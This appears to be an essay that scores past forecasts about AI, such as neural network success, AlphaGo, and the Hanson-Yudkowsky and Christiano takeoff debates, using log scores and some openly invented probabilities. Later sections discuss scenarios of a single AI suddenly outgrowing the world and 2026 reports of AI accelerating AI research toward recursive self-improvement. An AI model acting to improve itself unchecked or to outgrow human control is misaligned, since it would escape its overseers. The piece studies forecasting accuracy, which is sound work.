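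Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, is probably the best-known skeptic. He favors combining neural networks with systems that work through explicit rules and symbols, as the title of his Lex Fridman Podcast interview, *Toward a Hybrid of Deep Learning and Symbolic AI*, indicates. The idea dates back at least to around 1990, when Minsky, in his essay *Logical vs. Analogical*, called purely numerical networks "inherently deficient in abilities to reason well" and thought that purely symbolic systems had serious limitations too.

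Marcus's general position is difficult to score. If a neural network writes a program, runs it and uses the result, Marcus could call that a hybrid, while his opponents could call it a network using a tool. His doubts about pure deep learning are easier to compare with what his contemporaries believed. They were close to the majority view among language researchers even in 2022, so they would barely lower his score relative to that group, however badly they score against outcomes.

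### Whether they would be hard to understand and make safe

Researchers were already warning in the 1990s that neural networks were opaque. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) quotes one who wrote in 1996 that people could test a network but would not typically know exactly how it worked. Authors made similar points in 1999, 2005 and 2009. The post calls this a common view, not a consensus. The quotations come largely from people concerned with safety, who would naturally worry about opacity more than others. Some researchers were trying to extract readable rules from networks, but MIRI considered their methods primitive.

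Later sources support this. Scherer wrote in 2017 that opacity had long attracted criticism and that concern had grown with deep learning. A Scientific American article called deep networks "notoriously opaque" and reported that intelligence analysts worried about using a model they couldn't explain to the secretary of defense.

A forecaster therefore gets very little credit for warning about opacity. If informed people gave a 90% chance that networks would stay hard to understand, a forecaster who said 95% gains log₂(0.95/0.9) = 0.08 bits. If they had given it only a 20% chance, the same forecast would gain 2.2 bits, but the sources from 1996 to 2017 don't suggest that people commonly expected networks to become easy to understand.

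People disagreed more about whether opacity would make AI dangerous. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a discussion that October between MIRI and several critics. One critic, Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, accepted that nobody could understand exactly what a perceptual system was doing internally, but doubted that an AI using such methods would necessarily be dangerous. Another critic, Jacob Steinhardt, wasn't convinced that researchers had to build in safety from the start.

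Yudkowsky's answer was more qualified than many summaries of his views. He called statistical machine learning "fine" at its current level of power, but said he would be much more worried about the same algorithms running on a moon-sized computer. He was also willing to include a well-understood statistical vision system in a safe AI, as long as it didn't make policy decisions.

Scoring this warning against what contemporaries believed requires an agreed test of danger. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave an average probability of 18% that high-level machine intelligence would be extremely bad for humanity in the long run, and the highly cited authors among them gave 8%. Those figures could be the baseline for a forecast of catastrophe, but they cover every kind of AI, not just neural networks, and the outcome is still unknown.

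### What Yudkowsky expected

Yudkowsky's best-known statement on the subject is a blog post called "Logical or Connectionist AI?". MinibearRex (2012), who reposted it for discussion, dates it to 17 November 2008. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that neural networks had been "'failing' (i.e., not yet succeeding) to produce real AI for 30 years now". He added that this alone didn't support any particular conclusion. He objected to people still marketing an old method as a revolution. He was much firmer about traditional rule-based AI, which he expected never to produce general intelligence, even on a computer the size of the moon.

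Branwen says that Yudkowsky never denied that neural networks could work, and objected mainly that they were too opaque to trust with great power. In support of this, Yudkowsky warned in a 2008 paper that "neural networks are opaque" and that people can't easily change this. But in the November post he called a neural network "more analyzable" than a typical logic program, because more of its work happened inside the computer, where he could look at it. His concern about opacity therefore doesn't explain everything he wrote.

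One critic collected other passages and argued that nobody who expected neural networks to succeed would have written them. In one, Yudkowsky compared a standard network's resemblance to a brain with a voodoo doll's resemblance to its victim. In a comment under the November post, he wrote "I'm no fan of neurons". A defender replied that Yudkowsky was attacking the bad argument that networks must be intelligent because brains are. The defender also said that the networks of 2007 weren't enough to produce the later breakthroughs, but accepted the passages as evidence against Yudkowsky's sense of which research would work.

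According to a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yudkowsky said in a Facebook group about AI risk in 2015 or 2016 that deep learning wasn't the "royal road" to general AI and that symbolic approaches were more likely to succeed. Another commenter asked for the post and said it would count against Yudkowsky's record if he had written it. The only source is the first commenter's memory, so the claim shouldn't be scored as a dated forecast.

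Branwen, however, also understood Yudkowsky to have been skeptical that deep learning would go from its early successes to general AI, and wrote that Yudkowsky had admitted being wrong about the timing. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had called this a wrong prediction in an interview. The main remaining dispute is whether he preferred symbolic methods. His 2008 dismissal of rule-based AI makes that less likely, unless he meant a different kind of symbolic system or had changed his mind.

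Yudkowsky gave no probabilities in these statements, so the table uses invented ones to show how each method would score him. The table assumes that neural networks came to lead the field and stayed hard to understand.

| Forecast | His probability | Others' probability | Outcome score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks will lead, when most people doubt it | 10% | 10% | −3.3 bits | 0 |
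| Networks will lead, when opinion is divided | 10% | 40% | −3.3 | −2.0 |
| Networks will stay opaque, when most people expect it | 95% | 90% | −0.1 | +0.1 |

Scored by outcome, the doubt is a serious error and the warning is nearly perfect. Scored relative to typical AI researchers in 2008, neither may count for much. Yudkowsky would score much worse relative to Hinton, LeCun and Bengio if they were as confident as their careers suggest. He would also score worse than Legg if fast progress towards human-level AI proves Legg's dates right.

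Yudkowsky's defender also raised the possibility that Yudkowsky would have kept quiet if he had foreseen the success of neural networks, because he thought it would be dangerous. The critic replied that Yudkowsky could have published a hash of his prediction, a string of characters that doesn't reveal the text but lets people check it once the author releases it. They disagreed about whether people who don't leave such a record should lose credit.

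Bayes' rule supports a small penalty for leaving no sealed prediction. Suppose someone who had foreseen the success of neural networks would have left one one time in five, and someone who hadn't would never have done so. Finding none then reduces the odds that the person foresaw it to 0.8 times what they were, a penalty of about a third of a bit. Someone who openly gave neural networks a 10% chance of success would lose far more under an outcome score, about 3.3 bits.

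## Claims of credit about AlphaGo

In October 2015 the computer program AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion at the board game Go, by five games to none. DeepMind, which built it, announced the result in late January 2016. In March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. In *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2016), wrote that this had happened a decade earlier than many people predicted.

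Most claims of credit about AlphaGo depend on whether informed people still thought at the end of 2015 that a win was ten years away. If they did, anyone who expected one sooner deserves a lot of credit. People did make that estimate, but in 2014, and some specialists never agreed with it.

### Where the ten years came from

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, Go*, explained why Go was hard for computers. A Go player can have more than 250 possible moves each turn, compared with about 40 in chess, and it is difficult to tell who is ahead. Around 2005, programmers found a way to avoid judging positions, called Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program plays out many random games from the current position and favors the moves that most often lead to wins. Programs improved quickly at first and then more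 slowly. By mid-2014 the best were as good as strong amateurs, and Schaeffer and colleagues expected them to match the masters "eventually", without giving a date.

Rémi Coulom did give a forecast. After his program, Crazy Stone, beat a top professional with a head start of four stones, a journalist asked him when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," he replied, adding that he didn't like making predictions. The interview appeared in Wired on 12 May 2014, according to American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on “The Mystery of Go”* (2014). Feng-Hsiung Hsu, chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue, had said much the same in 2007. If he also meant ten years, he was off by only about a year.

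Forecasts based on trend lines differed depending on when people made them. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the progress of Go programs and expected a superhuman one in four years, which was a year too early. In 2014 Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that programs were gaining about one amateur rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade.

The ten-year estimate was therefore reasonable in 2014, and one of the best Go programmers held it. But it was based on a reluctant guess and a trend line. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote in early 2016 that he knew of no rigorous attempt to find out what experts thought about the future of computer Go.

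### What specialists knew by the end of 2015

In December 2014, two papers applied deep neural networks to Go. Earlier, simpler systems trained to guess a strong amateur's next move were right 30% to 41% of the time. According to *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014), such attempts hadn't generally produced programs with much skill. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang et al., 2014) reported that a 12-layer network guessed professionals' moves correctly 55% of the time. It played as well as a leading program that simulated two million positions per move, even though the network didn't look ahead. Two of the paper's four authors worked at DeepMind, so its readers knew that the company was interested in Go.

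Readers disagreed about what the result meant. Uberdude (2016), a strong amateur on a Go forum, recalled some scepticism there about whether guessing 55% of moves implied strong play. Specialists in game-playing programs seem to have been more impressed. Brundage reported that in early 2015 he asked Michael Bowling, who had led work that essentially solved a form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling said five years at most. Brundage also cited a gathering of game-AI experts who generally agreed that a concerted effort by a company like Google could speed up progress. Over the following year, a Facebook program using neural networks gained two or three amateur ranks in a few months.

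Go players were slower to change their minds. Toby Manning, who refereed AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui, told Scientific American that people had expected to wait "another 10 years or so" and that he had expected Fan to win.

The best evidence is a question posted on Metaculus on 22 December 2015, *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (Adrian, 2015). *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) reports that the forecast was 30% before the news about Fan Hui and 90% afterwards. At a constant 30% chance each year, the cumulative chance would reach 50% in just under two years, so these forecasters were not expecting to wait ten. The jump to 90% shows that the news still surprised them.

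After the announcement, journalists repeated the longer estimate without naming anyone who had made it. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* put the expected date "at least a decade away", and CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* attributed a similar figure to the AI world in general.

### How the credit shrinks

Suppose a forecaster gave a 60% chance that a program would beat a professional Go player without a handicap by the end of 2016. How much credit they deserve depends on when they made the forecast and whom they disagreed with.

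No survey of AI researchers from 2014 covers the question, so the reference comes from the two versions of the ten-year line. The weak reading used earlier takes "maybe ten years" as an even chance within the decade, which gives 1 − 0.5^0.26 = 17% for the 2.6 years from May 2014. The strong reading takes "at least a decade away" as 95% confidence that it wouldn't happen within the decade, which gives 1 − 0.95^0.26 = 1.3% for the same period. For Bowling's answer, the low figure in the table takes his five years as an even chance and the high one as a 95% chance. Go programmers don't appear to have recorded probabilities in late 2015, so the last row assumes 50%.

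| Reference | Date | Chance of a win by the end of 2016 | Gain for a forecaster who said 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, "at least a decade" | May 2014 | 1.3% | +5.5 bits |
| AI researchers, "maybe ten years" | May 2014 | 17% | +1.8 |
| Bowling, "five years at most" | early 2015 | 23–68% | +1.4 to −0.2 |
| Metaculus | December 2015 | 30% | +1.0 |
| Go programmers (assumed) | late 2015 | 50% | +0.3 |

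Someone who said 60% in May 2014 can fairly claim the credit in the first two rows, but someone who said it in December 2015 can't, because by then the networks were public and the programs were improving fast. People who say only that they "saw AlphaGo coming" could belong in any row, so they need to show a date. Bowling's forecast was about superhuman play, which is harder than beating one professional, so his probability for this question was likely nearer the top of the range.

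### The match with Lee Sedol

By the time of the match, expecting AlphaGo to win was no longer unusual. In January, a researcher quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016) said that superhuman play now seemed "quite likely" to be within reach. The day before the first game, forecasts on Good Judgment Open and Metaculus put AlphaGo's chance of winning at 65% and 64%. Even a forecaster who was certain of the result gained only log₂(1/0.65) = 0.62 bits over the Good Judgment Open forecast.

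An evaluator could easily compare against the wrong forecast. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) shows a final forecast of 98%, but the question stayed open until AlphaGo was leading 2–0. A forecaster who said 80% before the match scores 0.3 bits better than the 65% forecast and 0.3 bits worse than the 98% one.

Go players mostly expected Lee to win. In a forum poll discussed in Uberdude's (2016) *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win*, 80 of 113 voters chose Lee, 23 chose AlphaGo and 10 thought it too close to call. At least five of the votes for AlphaGo seem to have come after the match, because the page now shows 12 votes for the correct score and Uberdude counted seven when the match ended. If those five are excluded and everyone who chose a winner gave that player at least an even chance, the voters' average probability for AlphaGo was between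 13% and 58%. The 65% forecast beats the lower figure by 2.3 bits and the higher one by 0.2 bits.

Knowing more about Go didn't help much, because the main uncertainty was how far AlphaGo had improved since October. One superforecaster on Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 10% chance of winning, then lowered it to 5%. He argued that Fan was far weaker than Lee and had still won two of the informal games, and that chess programs had taken nine years to go from beating an international master to beating the world champion. Another user replied that DeepMind had chosen the date itself and offered a $1 million prize, which made little sense if it expected to lose. The superforecaster said he didn't want to read too much into DeepMind's behaviour. His 5% forecast scored 3.7 bits worse than the site's forecast.

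Forecasters may then have overcorrected. When AlphaGo led 2–0, the Metaculus question *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining* stood at 25%, and Lee won the fourth game. Anyone who had given him an even chance of winning at least one of those games gained one bit, more than anyone could have gained by predicting the winner of the match.

### How much came from effort and hardware

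Brundage argued before the Lee match that people were more surprised than they should have been, because they were comparing AlphaGo with programs built on a much smaller scale. AlphaGo's largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, more than any earlier Go program on record. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on it, compared with one or two on Facebook's program. In DeepMind's tests, changing only the hardware raised AlphaGo's Elo rating, which measures playing strength, from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, roughly the difference between an amateur and a professional.

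He concluded that AlphaGo's advantage on equal hardware was unclear and certainly smaller than it looked. He still thought the achievement impressive. AlphaGo's networks could match earlier programs without any search, so the method mattered as well as the hardware.

This argument doesn't change anyone's score, because the question included the possibility that a rich company would take an interest. Someone who gave a win a 5% chance because they expected only small teams to try was still wrong. But if much of the jump came from spending, AlphaGo provides less support for the idea that a single new insight can suddenly transform AI.

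Brundage himself has a claim to credit, because he said on Twitter, well before the announcement, that Coulom was too pessimistic. The win was more likely on his view than on Coulom's, but he reports no probability, and he wasn't a contrarian compared with Bowling.

Christiano made a similar case in a September 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky. By his account, Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980. The AlphaGo that beat Fan was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier. One of those stones came from extra computing power, so that version was close to the trend. He said that more computing power then took the program most of the way to Lee's level.

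The larger jump came in 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. Christiano estimated that it was about 3,200 Elo points above the 2012 programs. At the earlier rate of 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He thought the rating method and extra hardware explained some of this, but he raised his estimate during the conversation from about five years ahead to about ten.

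Yudkowsky objected that people can usually find a measure in hindsight that makes progress seem smooth, and that going from a good amateur to a top professional in four years was an enormous leap. Christiano replied that his graph of the trend dated from 2014. This answers the objection about hindsight, at least for the years before AlphaGo.

### What Yudkowsky claimed, and Hanson's reply

The earliest claim on Yudkowsky's behalf comes from a commenter who heard him speak at a party in March 2005. The commenter recalls him saying that an AI beating Go champions would be a sign of real progress towards AGI, and counts this as a success because AI advanced faster after AlphaGo. Another commenter replied, correctly, that the claim was "far too nebulous" to score. The first commenter admits never having written it down before, and hindsight could have improved the memory. Even if the memory is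 accurate, Yudkowsky said what a win would mean but gave no date or probability for one. Many contemporaries would probably have agreed with him, since Go was a famous unsolved problem in AI. If they gave 80% to the same idea and he gave 95%, he gained 0.25 bits on them.

In a post of 27 January 2016 about the victory over Fan, Yudkowsky wrote that in private conversation he had already named this kind of result, an unexpectedly strong Go program based on neural networks, as a warning sign. He took it as evidence that current algorithms were getting at something fundamental in human intelligence, and that progress doesn't always follow a smooth trend. Outsiders can't check what he said in private, and he gave no probability in the post.

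Some readers disputed his interpretation at the time. In the LessWrong discussion *AlphaGo* (2016), one objected that the argument "proves too much", because people could have drawn the same conclusion when programs beat professionals at checkers or chess. The commenter also thought AlphaGo had used neural networks for the kind of task they were already good at. If so, the win was nearly as likely if general AI was far off as if it was near, and it should hardly have changed anyone's mind about which was true.

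Yudkowsky did poorly on the match itself. He admitted in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017) that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. In 2021 he recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee and that he hadn't disagreed. A reader then found the forecasts of 65% and 64%. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant superforecasters in particular, not everyone on those sites, and linked to an example. He may be remembering that group correctly, but that doesn't improve his score. If he believed 20%, he did 1.7 bits worse than the 65% forecast that anyone could have read on Good Judgment Open.

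In the 2017 post, Yudkowsky nevertheless claimed AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. He recalled Hanson arguing that accumulated knowledge and specialised components from many companies mattered more than a system's basic design. AlphaGo Zero, built by one laboratory alone, discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, used a single simpler network, and surpassed human players after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky explained his lost bet by saying that reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own position was.

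That explanation is coherent, because a forecaster can be wrong and still be closer than a rival. Put expected progress on a scale with Hanson at 0 and Yudkowsky at 1, and give each of them a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the result is 1.5, Yudkowsky's relative log score is:

(1.5² − 0.5²) / 2 × log₂(e) = 1.44 bits

But the positions are invented, and the result depends on them. Hanson doesn't seem to have forecast when a program would master Go, so nobody can say how surprised he should have been.

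Hanson also denied that the result lay on any such scale. He replied that computer science had long produced simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more, which he compared to going from N tools to N + 1. He agreed that architecture can matter a great deal for such a tool, but his claim was about systems as broad as the whole economy, which he expected to need many tools in complicated combinations.

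If Hanson expected such tools to keep appearing, AlphaGo Zero was only slightly less likely on his view than on Yudkowsky's. If Hanson's view gave it a 20% chance and Yudkowsky's 30%, for example, Yudkowsky would gain 0.58 bits. One commenter thought Hanson was wrong to treat the evidence as practically zero, since earlier Go programs had relied on much more specialised knowledge and AlphaGo Zero had done better by discarding it. This objection seems fair and supports a small gain for Yudkowsky, though much less than he would have gained by correctly forecasting the event.

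Hanson has since said, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that his view would change further if he saw examples of big, lumpy innovations that make a large difference to a system's performance. Christiano estimated that AlphaGo Zero was about ten years ahead of its trend, which sounds like such an innovation within Go. Before the next one arrives, the two sides would have to agree on how broad a system must be for the innovation to count.

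## Claims of credit about takeoff

Yudkowsky's claim to have done better than Hanson helped start the 2022 argument about his track record. The claim concerns a debate that began in 2008 about whether a single AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. In 2021 Yudkowsky had a related dispute with Christiano, who expected AI to transform the world quickly but without a sudden break from earlier trends.

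*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the original blog posts, a transcript of a 2011 in-person debate, and later summaries. Yudkowsky thought an AI would probably become far smarter than anything else within weeks or hours, and would soon make advances that would take humans decades. He called this "foom". Hanson also expected an economy with machine intelligence to grow very fast, but thought many AIs, their owners and their suppliers would improve together.

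Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, so a small team can't get far ahead just by improving its own tools. Yudkowsky replied that the outcome depends on how quickly a system's output feeds back into its own design. He thought this explained why Engelbart hadn't taken over the world as human brains had.

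People often call Christiano's view "slow takeoff", though he didn't expect progress to be slow. He argued that the real disagreement is about the period before superintelligence. If takeoff is slow, less advanced AI will already have changed the world a great deal by the time superintelligence arrives. Christiano described this as AI having a larger impact "sooner". Yudkowsky objected to that word because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects to come later, counting from 2021.

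### 1a3orn's review of the Hanson debate

1a3orn (2023), in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, tried to settle which of the two had predicted better. To avoid picking especially good or bad predictions, 1a3orn used only the collected debate, about 700 pages written between 2008 and 2013, and considered only predictions on which strong evidence had since appeared. For each one, 1a3orn asked whose view would have left a believer more surprised by events. A relative log score makes the same comparison numerically.

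1a3orn gave Yudkowsky two of the five clearer items. One was about Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by entering facts by hand as logical statements. Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Cyc's founder thought. Yudkowsky called nearly all of it "bogus", and today's language models work without it. The other was about emulations, which are scanned human brains running on computers. Hanson thought they were slightly more likely to arrive before AI built from designed algorithms, while Yudkowsky expected AI first. AI is now far ahead, but 1a3orn counted this as a small gain for Yudkowsky because both men had been so unsure about dates.

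Hanson won the other three:

- **Sharing what AIs have learned.** Yudkowsky thought that two AIs would find it hard to exchange learned content even if they had the same design, because their thoughts would be "written in a different language". Hanson expected designs to converge, which would make sharing easier.
- **Transferring improvements.** Yudkowsky expected an improvement to one AI to be of little use to others. In practice, a better version of the transformer, the network design behind most current systems, helps with language, speech and images alike.
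- **Computing power against algorithms.** Yudkowsky thought a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously".

Commenters on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* disputed the item on sharing more than any other. One pointed out that averaging two networks' weights can combine what they know only if they shared a starting point and early training. Another would have given the item to Yudkowsky, because developers mostly retrain systems without reusing anything. Others replied that hobbyists were already improving small models by training them on text written by GPT-4. Both sides have a point. Hanson was right that designs would converge, but Yudkowsky was talking about copying another model's thoughts, and learning from its text is more like reading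 its books.

The objections on computing power are weaker. One commenter argued that researchers in 2008 would have made a lot of progress with the paper that introduced the transformer, even without modern chips. Another noted that a laptop can run a language model once someone has trained it. But that laptop dated from 2023, and its model was much worse than the best ones and couldn't keep learning. Yudkowsky had said that AI didn't need a lot of computing power, but nobody has built anything close to today's leading systems without it.

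1a3orn found two more items too unclear to judge. One was whether AI would need accumulated human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero didn't need it, but DeepMind's StarCraft II player needed human games to start learning, and GPT-4 learned from a large share of everything people have written. The other was whether progress would come from a few big insights, which Yudkowsky put at about ten, or from many small ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 to about a hundred little things. A commenter replied that the main difference was more computing power, and bet that a simple program with at most two new insights would match GPT-4 within three years.

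1a3orn judged that Hanson did a little better overall, and could see a case for anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson. The lead is probably smaller than three items to two suggests. The items on sharing and on transferring improvements both depend mainly on whether AI designs converged, so an evaluator who counts related questions once would score the two men as tied. 1a3orn also left out one of Hanson's clearest misses. Hanson predicted that AIs able to use Cyc would be feasible "well before" AIs able to use ordinary human writing, but language models learned to use ordinary writing first.

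An evaluator who uses one document can't search a whole career for embarrassing quotations, but still has to decide which passages count as predictions. 1a3orn skimmed the parts that seemed irrelevant and warned of possibly missing major statements. One commenter who reread the debate thought Yudkowsky came off better, even though he had dismissed large, simple neural networks.

### What AI researchers thought in 2008

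The review compares the two men only with each other. Beating Hanson on Cyc earns Yudkowsky little credit if most AI researchers already doubted Cyc, as they may well have. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, four years later, only 21% of respondents chose logic-based systems as a likely contributor to human-level AI. Suppose Yudkowsky gave a 97% chance that leading AI systems would do without Cyc, Hanson gave 30% and the field gave 80%. Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.97/0.3) = 1.7 bits over Hanson but only log₂(0.97/0.8) = 0.3 bits over the field.

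Hanson's win on computing power may shrink in the same way. He described his doubts about new designs as "the usual lore among older artificial intelligence researchers", which suggests he was repeating an established view. In the later survey, 37% of respondents chose faster hardware. If Hanson gave an 80% chance that progress would depend heavily on computing power, while the field gave 60% and Yudkowsky 20%, then Hanson scores 2 bits more than Yudkowsky but only 0.4 more than the field. Yudkowsky scores 1.6 bits less than the field.

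The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, mentioned toolkits that were bringing sophisticated methods to developers well outside the research community. This is only a hint, but if researchers could already see methods spreading like this, Hanson was closer than Yudkowsky to informed opinion on the transfer of improvements. AI researchers presumably expected their own field to succeed before emulations did, so Yudkowsky would gain little credit over them on that question.

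The same panel is the best evidence of what researchers thought about takeoff itself. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. They were skeptical overall of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. They also doubted a "coming singularity" and recommended telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely. Some wanted more research to define an intelligence explosion better, so they may not all have been rejecting the same thing.

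This reference point goes out of date quickly. Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds five years later, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. Someone who first predicted rapid takeoff in 2014 therefore faced a less skeptical field than Yudkowsky did in 2008.

### Scoring without a consensus

Horvitz and Selman's report gives no probabilities, and it doesn't distinguish Yudkowsky's sudden local jump from Hanson's fast growth across an economy. The table uses invented probabilities to show why the distinction matters. The last three columns are relative log scores in bits.

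| Outcome | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Panel | Yudkowsky over panel | Hanson over panel | Yudkowsky over Hanson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden local jump | 60% | 2% | 2% | +4.9 | 0 | +4.9 |
| Fast, widespread growth | 20% | 58% | 8% | +1.3 | +2.9 | −1.5 |
| Neither | 20% | 40% | 90% | −2.2 | −1.2 | −1.0 |

If growth is fast and widespread, Yudkowsky scores worse than Hanson but still better than the panel, because he took rapid change much more seriously than its members did. If growth is neither fast nor widespread, both men score worse than the panel, and Hanson's lead over Yudkowsky shows only that Hanson made the smaller error.

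Perhaps few people outside the debate had a view on narrower questions, such as whether AIs would be able to exchange learned content. An evaluator who finds no evidence of such views can calculate only the last column, and should label it a comparison between two people.

A base rate could replace the missing consensus, but the two men disagreed about which cases to count. Hanson pointed to farming and industry, where the first to adopt the new way of life gained much less of an advantage over everyone else than the first living things or the first humans had. Yudkowsky excluded both and asked about the two earlier occasions when, in his view, something had taken over the world. Laplace's rule, a simple way to estimate a probability from very few cases, adds one success and one failure to the record:

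Hanson's cases: (0 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 25%

Yudkowsky's cases: (2 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 75%

If a local takeover happens, a forecaster who gave it 80% gains 1.7 bits over a baseline of about 25% and 0.1 bits over a baseline of about 75%. Yudkowsky's list is the worse reference because it contains only successes, but Hanson's list is also unreliable because it has only two cases.

### Whether reality landed beyond Yudkowsky

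Yudkowsky has since claimed a larger victory. In a discussion with Ngo, he said that reality had turned out "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer on the Eliezer-Robin axis". He recalled Hanson expecting AI to need separate training for many specific areas, while he himself had argued that a complex design could work across areas. GPT-3 had a simpler design than Yudkowsky expected and worked across more areas.

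Yudkowsky remembered arguing in the debate that humans can design cars without a special part of the brain for it, but 1a3orn searched the debate and couldn't find that argument. Yudkowsky did write something similar, that an AI able to replace a human biologist could also learn many other jobs. But that was about how much such an AI could do, and he didn't clearly say its design would be simple. The part of the claim about Hanson has better support, because he had called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical design could produce human-level intelligence.

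Critics reply that deep learning differed from what both men expected, so it doesn't belong on a line between them. Its designs are simple and general, which surprised Hanson more, but it needs vast amounts of computing power and human writing, which surprised Yudkowsky more. The earlier bell-curve calculation for AlphaGo Zero can be repeated with two scales, again using invented positions. Hanson is at 0 and Yudkowsky at 1 for simplicity of design, and they swap places for the resources needed. If reality is at 1.5 on both scales, beyond both men's positions, Yudkowsky gains 1.44 bits on simplicity, as he did in the earlier example, and Hanson gains 1.44 bits on resources, so neither gains anything overall. Although the positions are invented, the critics are right that counting only the first scale leaves out half of what happened. Neither scale measures how suddenly an AI might take off,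 which was the subject of the debate.

### Why the dispute with Christiano produced few bets

Yudkowsky and Christiano wanted to bet on takeoff but had trouble finding anything to bet on. Both expected existing trends to continue for a while, so they often made similar short-term forecasts. They disagreed most about the last few years before superintelligence, when winning a bet might not be worth much.

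Yudkowsky named events that he thought fitted Christiano's view better than his own, including ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year, a company spending $10 trillion to train one AI, and the world economy doubling within four years before the world ended. Christiano didn't expect the first two either, at least not before people had faced the danger from AI, but he was willing to bet on the third. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate, so it would be easy to recognize.

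The difficulty was deciding when Yudkowsky would win. Christiano suggested paying him once there was clearly no time left for several years of rapid growth, for example if the economy grew 50% in one year after growing less than 10% the year before. He admitted that it was unsatisfying to pay only just before the end, under somewhat arbitrary conditions. He also thought that events mostly undermine a worldview a little rather than refute it.

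The Olympiad bet was the clearest disagreement they found, and Christiano said in advance what a gold medal would mean to him. It would move him from perhaps a 30% chance of a hard takeoff, meaning a sudden one, to 50%. His odds would rise from 0.3/0.7 to 0.5/0.5, so he was treating gold as 2.3 times as likely if takeoff would be hard. With his overall 8% chance of gold, this implies:

Chance of gold if takeoff will be hard: 0.08 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 13%

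Chance of gold if it won't: 0.08 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 6%

Four years without a gold would have lowered his 30% only to about 28%.

An increase of 20 points seems large, because Christiano also wrote that the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. Few people had worked on theorem proving, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. His reason for updating was that gold would suggest takeoff depended more on engineering effort and social factors than on the steady growth of machine-learning systems. One commenter would have updated more for a gold in 2022 than in 2025. That seems right, since AI won silver in 2024, so gold a year later was not a great surprise. The medal is therefore better evidence that Christiano underestimated AI at mathematics than that takeoff will be sudden.

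### Where the evidence stands in late 2026

AI is now speeding up AI research, as all three men would have expected at some point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for each workday of their own. People still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because the work hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck.

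The agents still perform unevenly. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI's figures from November: the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, but failed at 75% of complex tasks involving the code that runs finished models. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He was describing AI that helps scientists build its successors, which falls far short of an AI improving itself alone.

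The best estimate of the overall effect comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. Lorica (2026) summarized the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Different analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4 times. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

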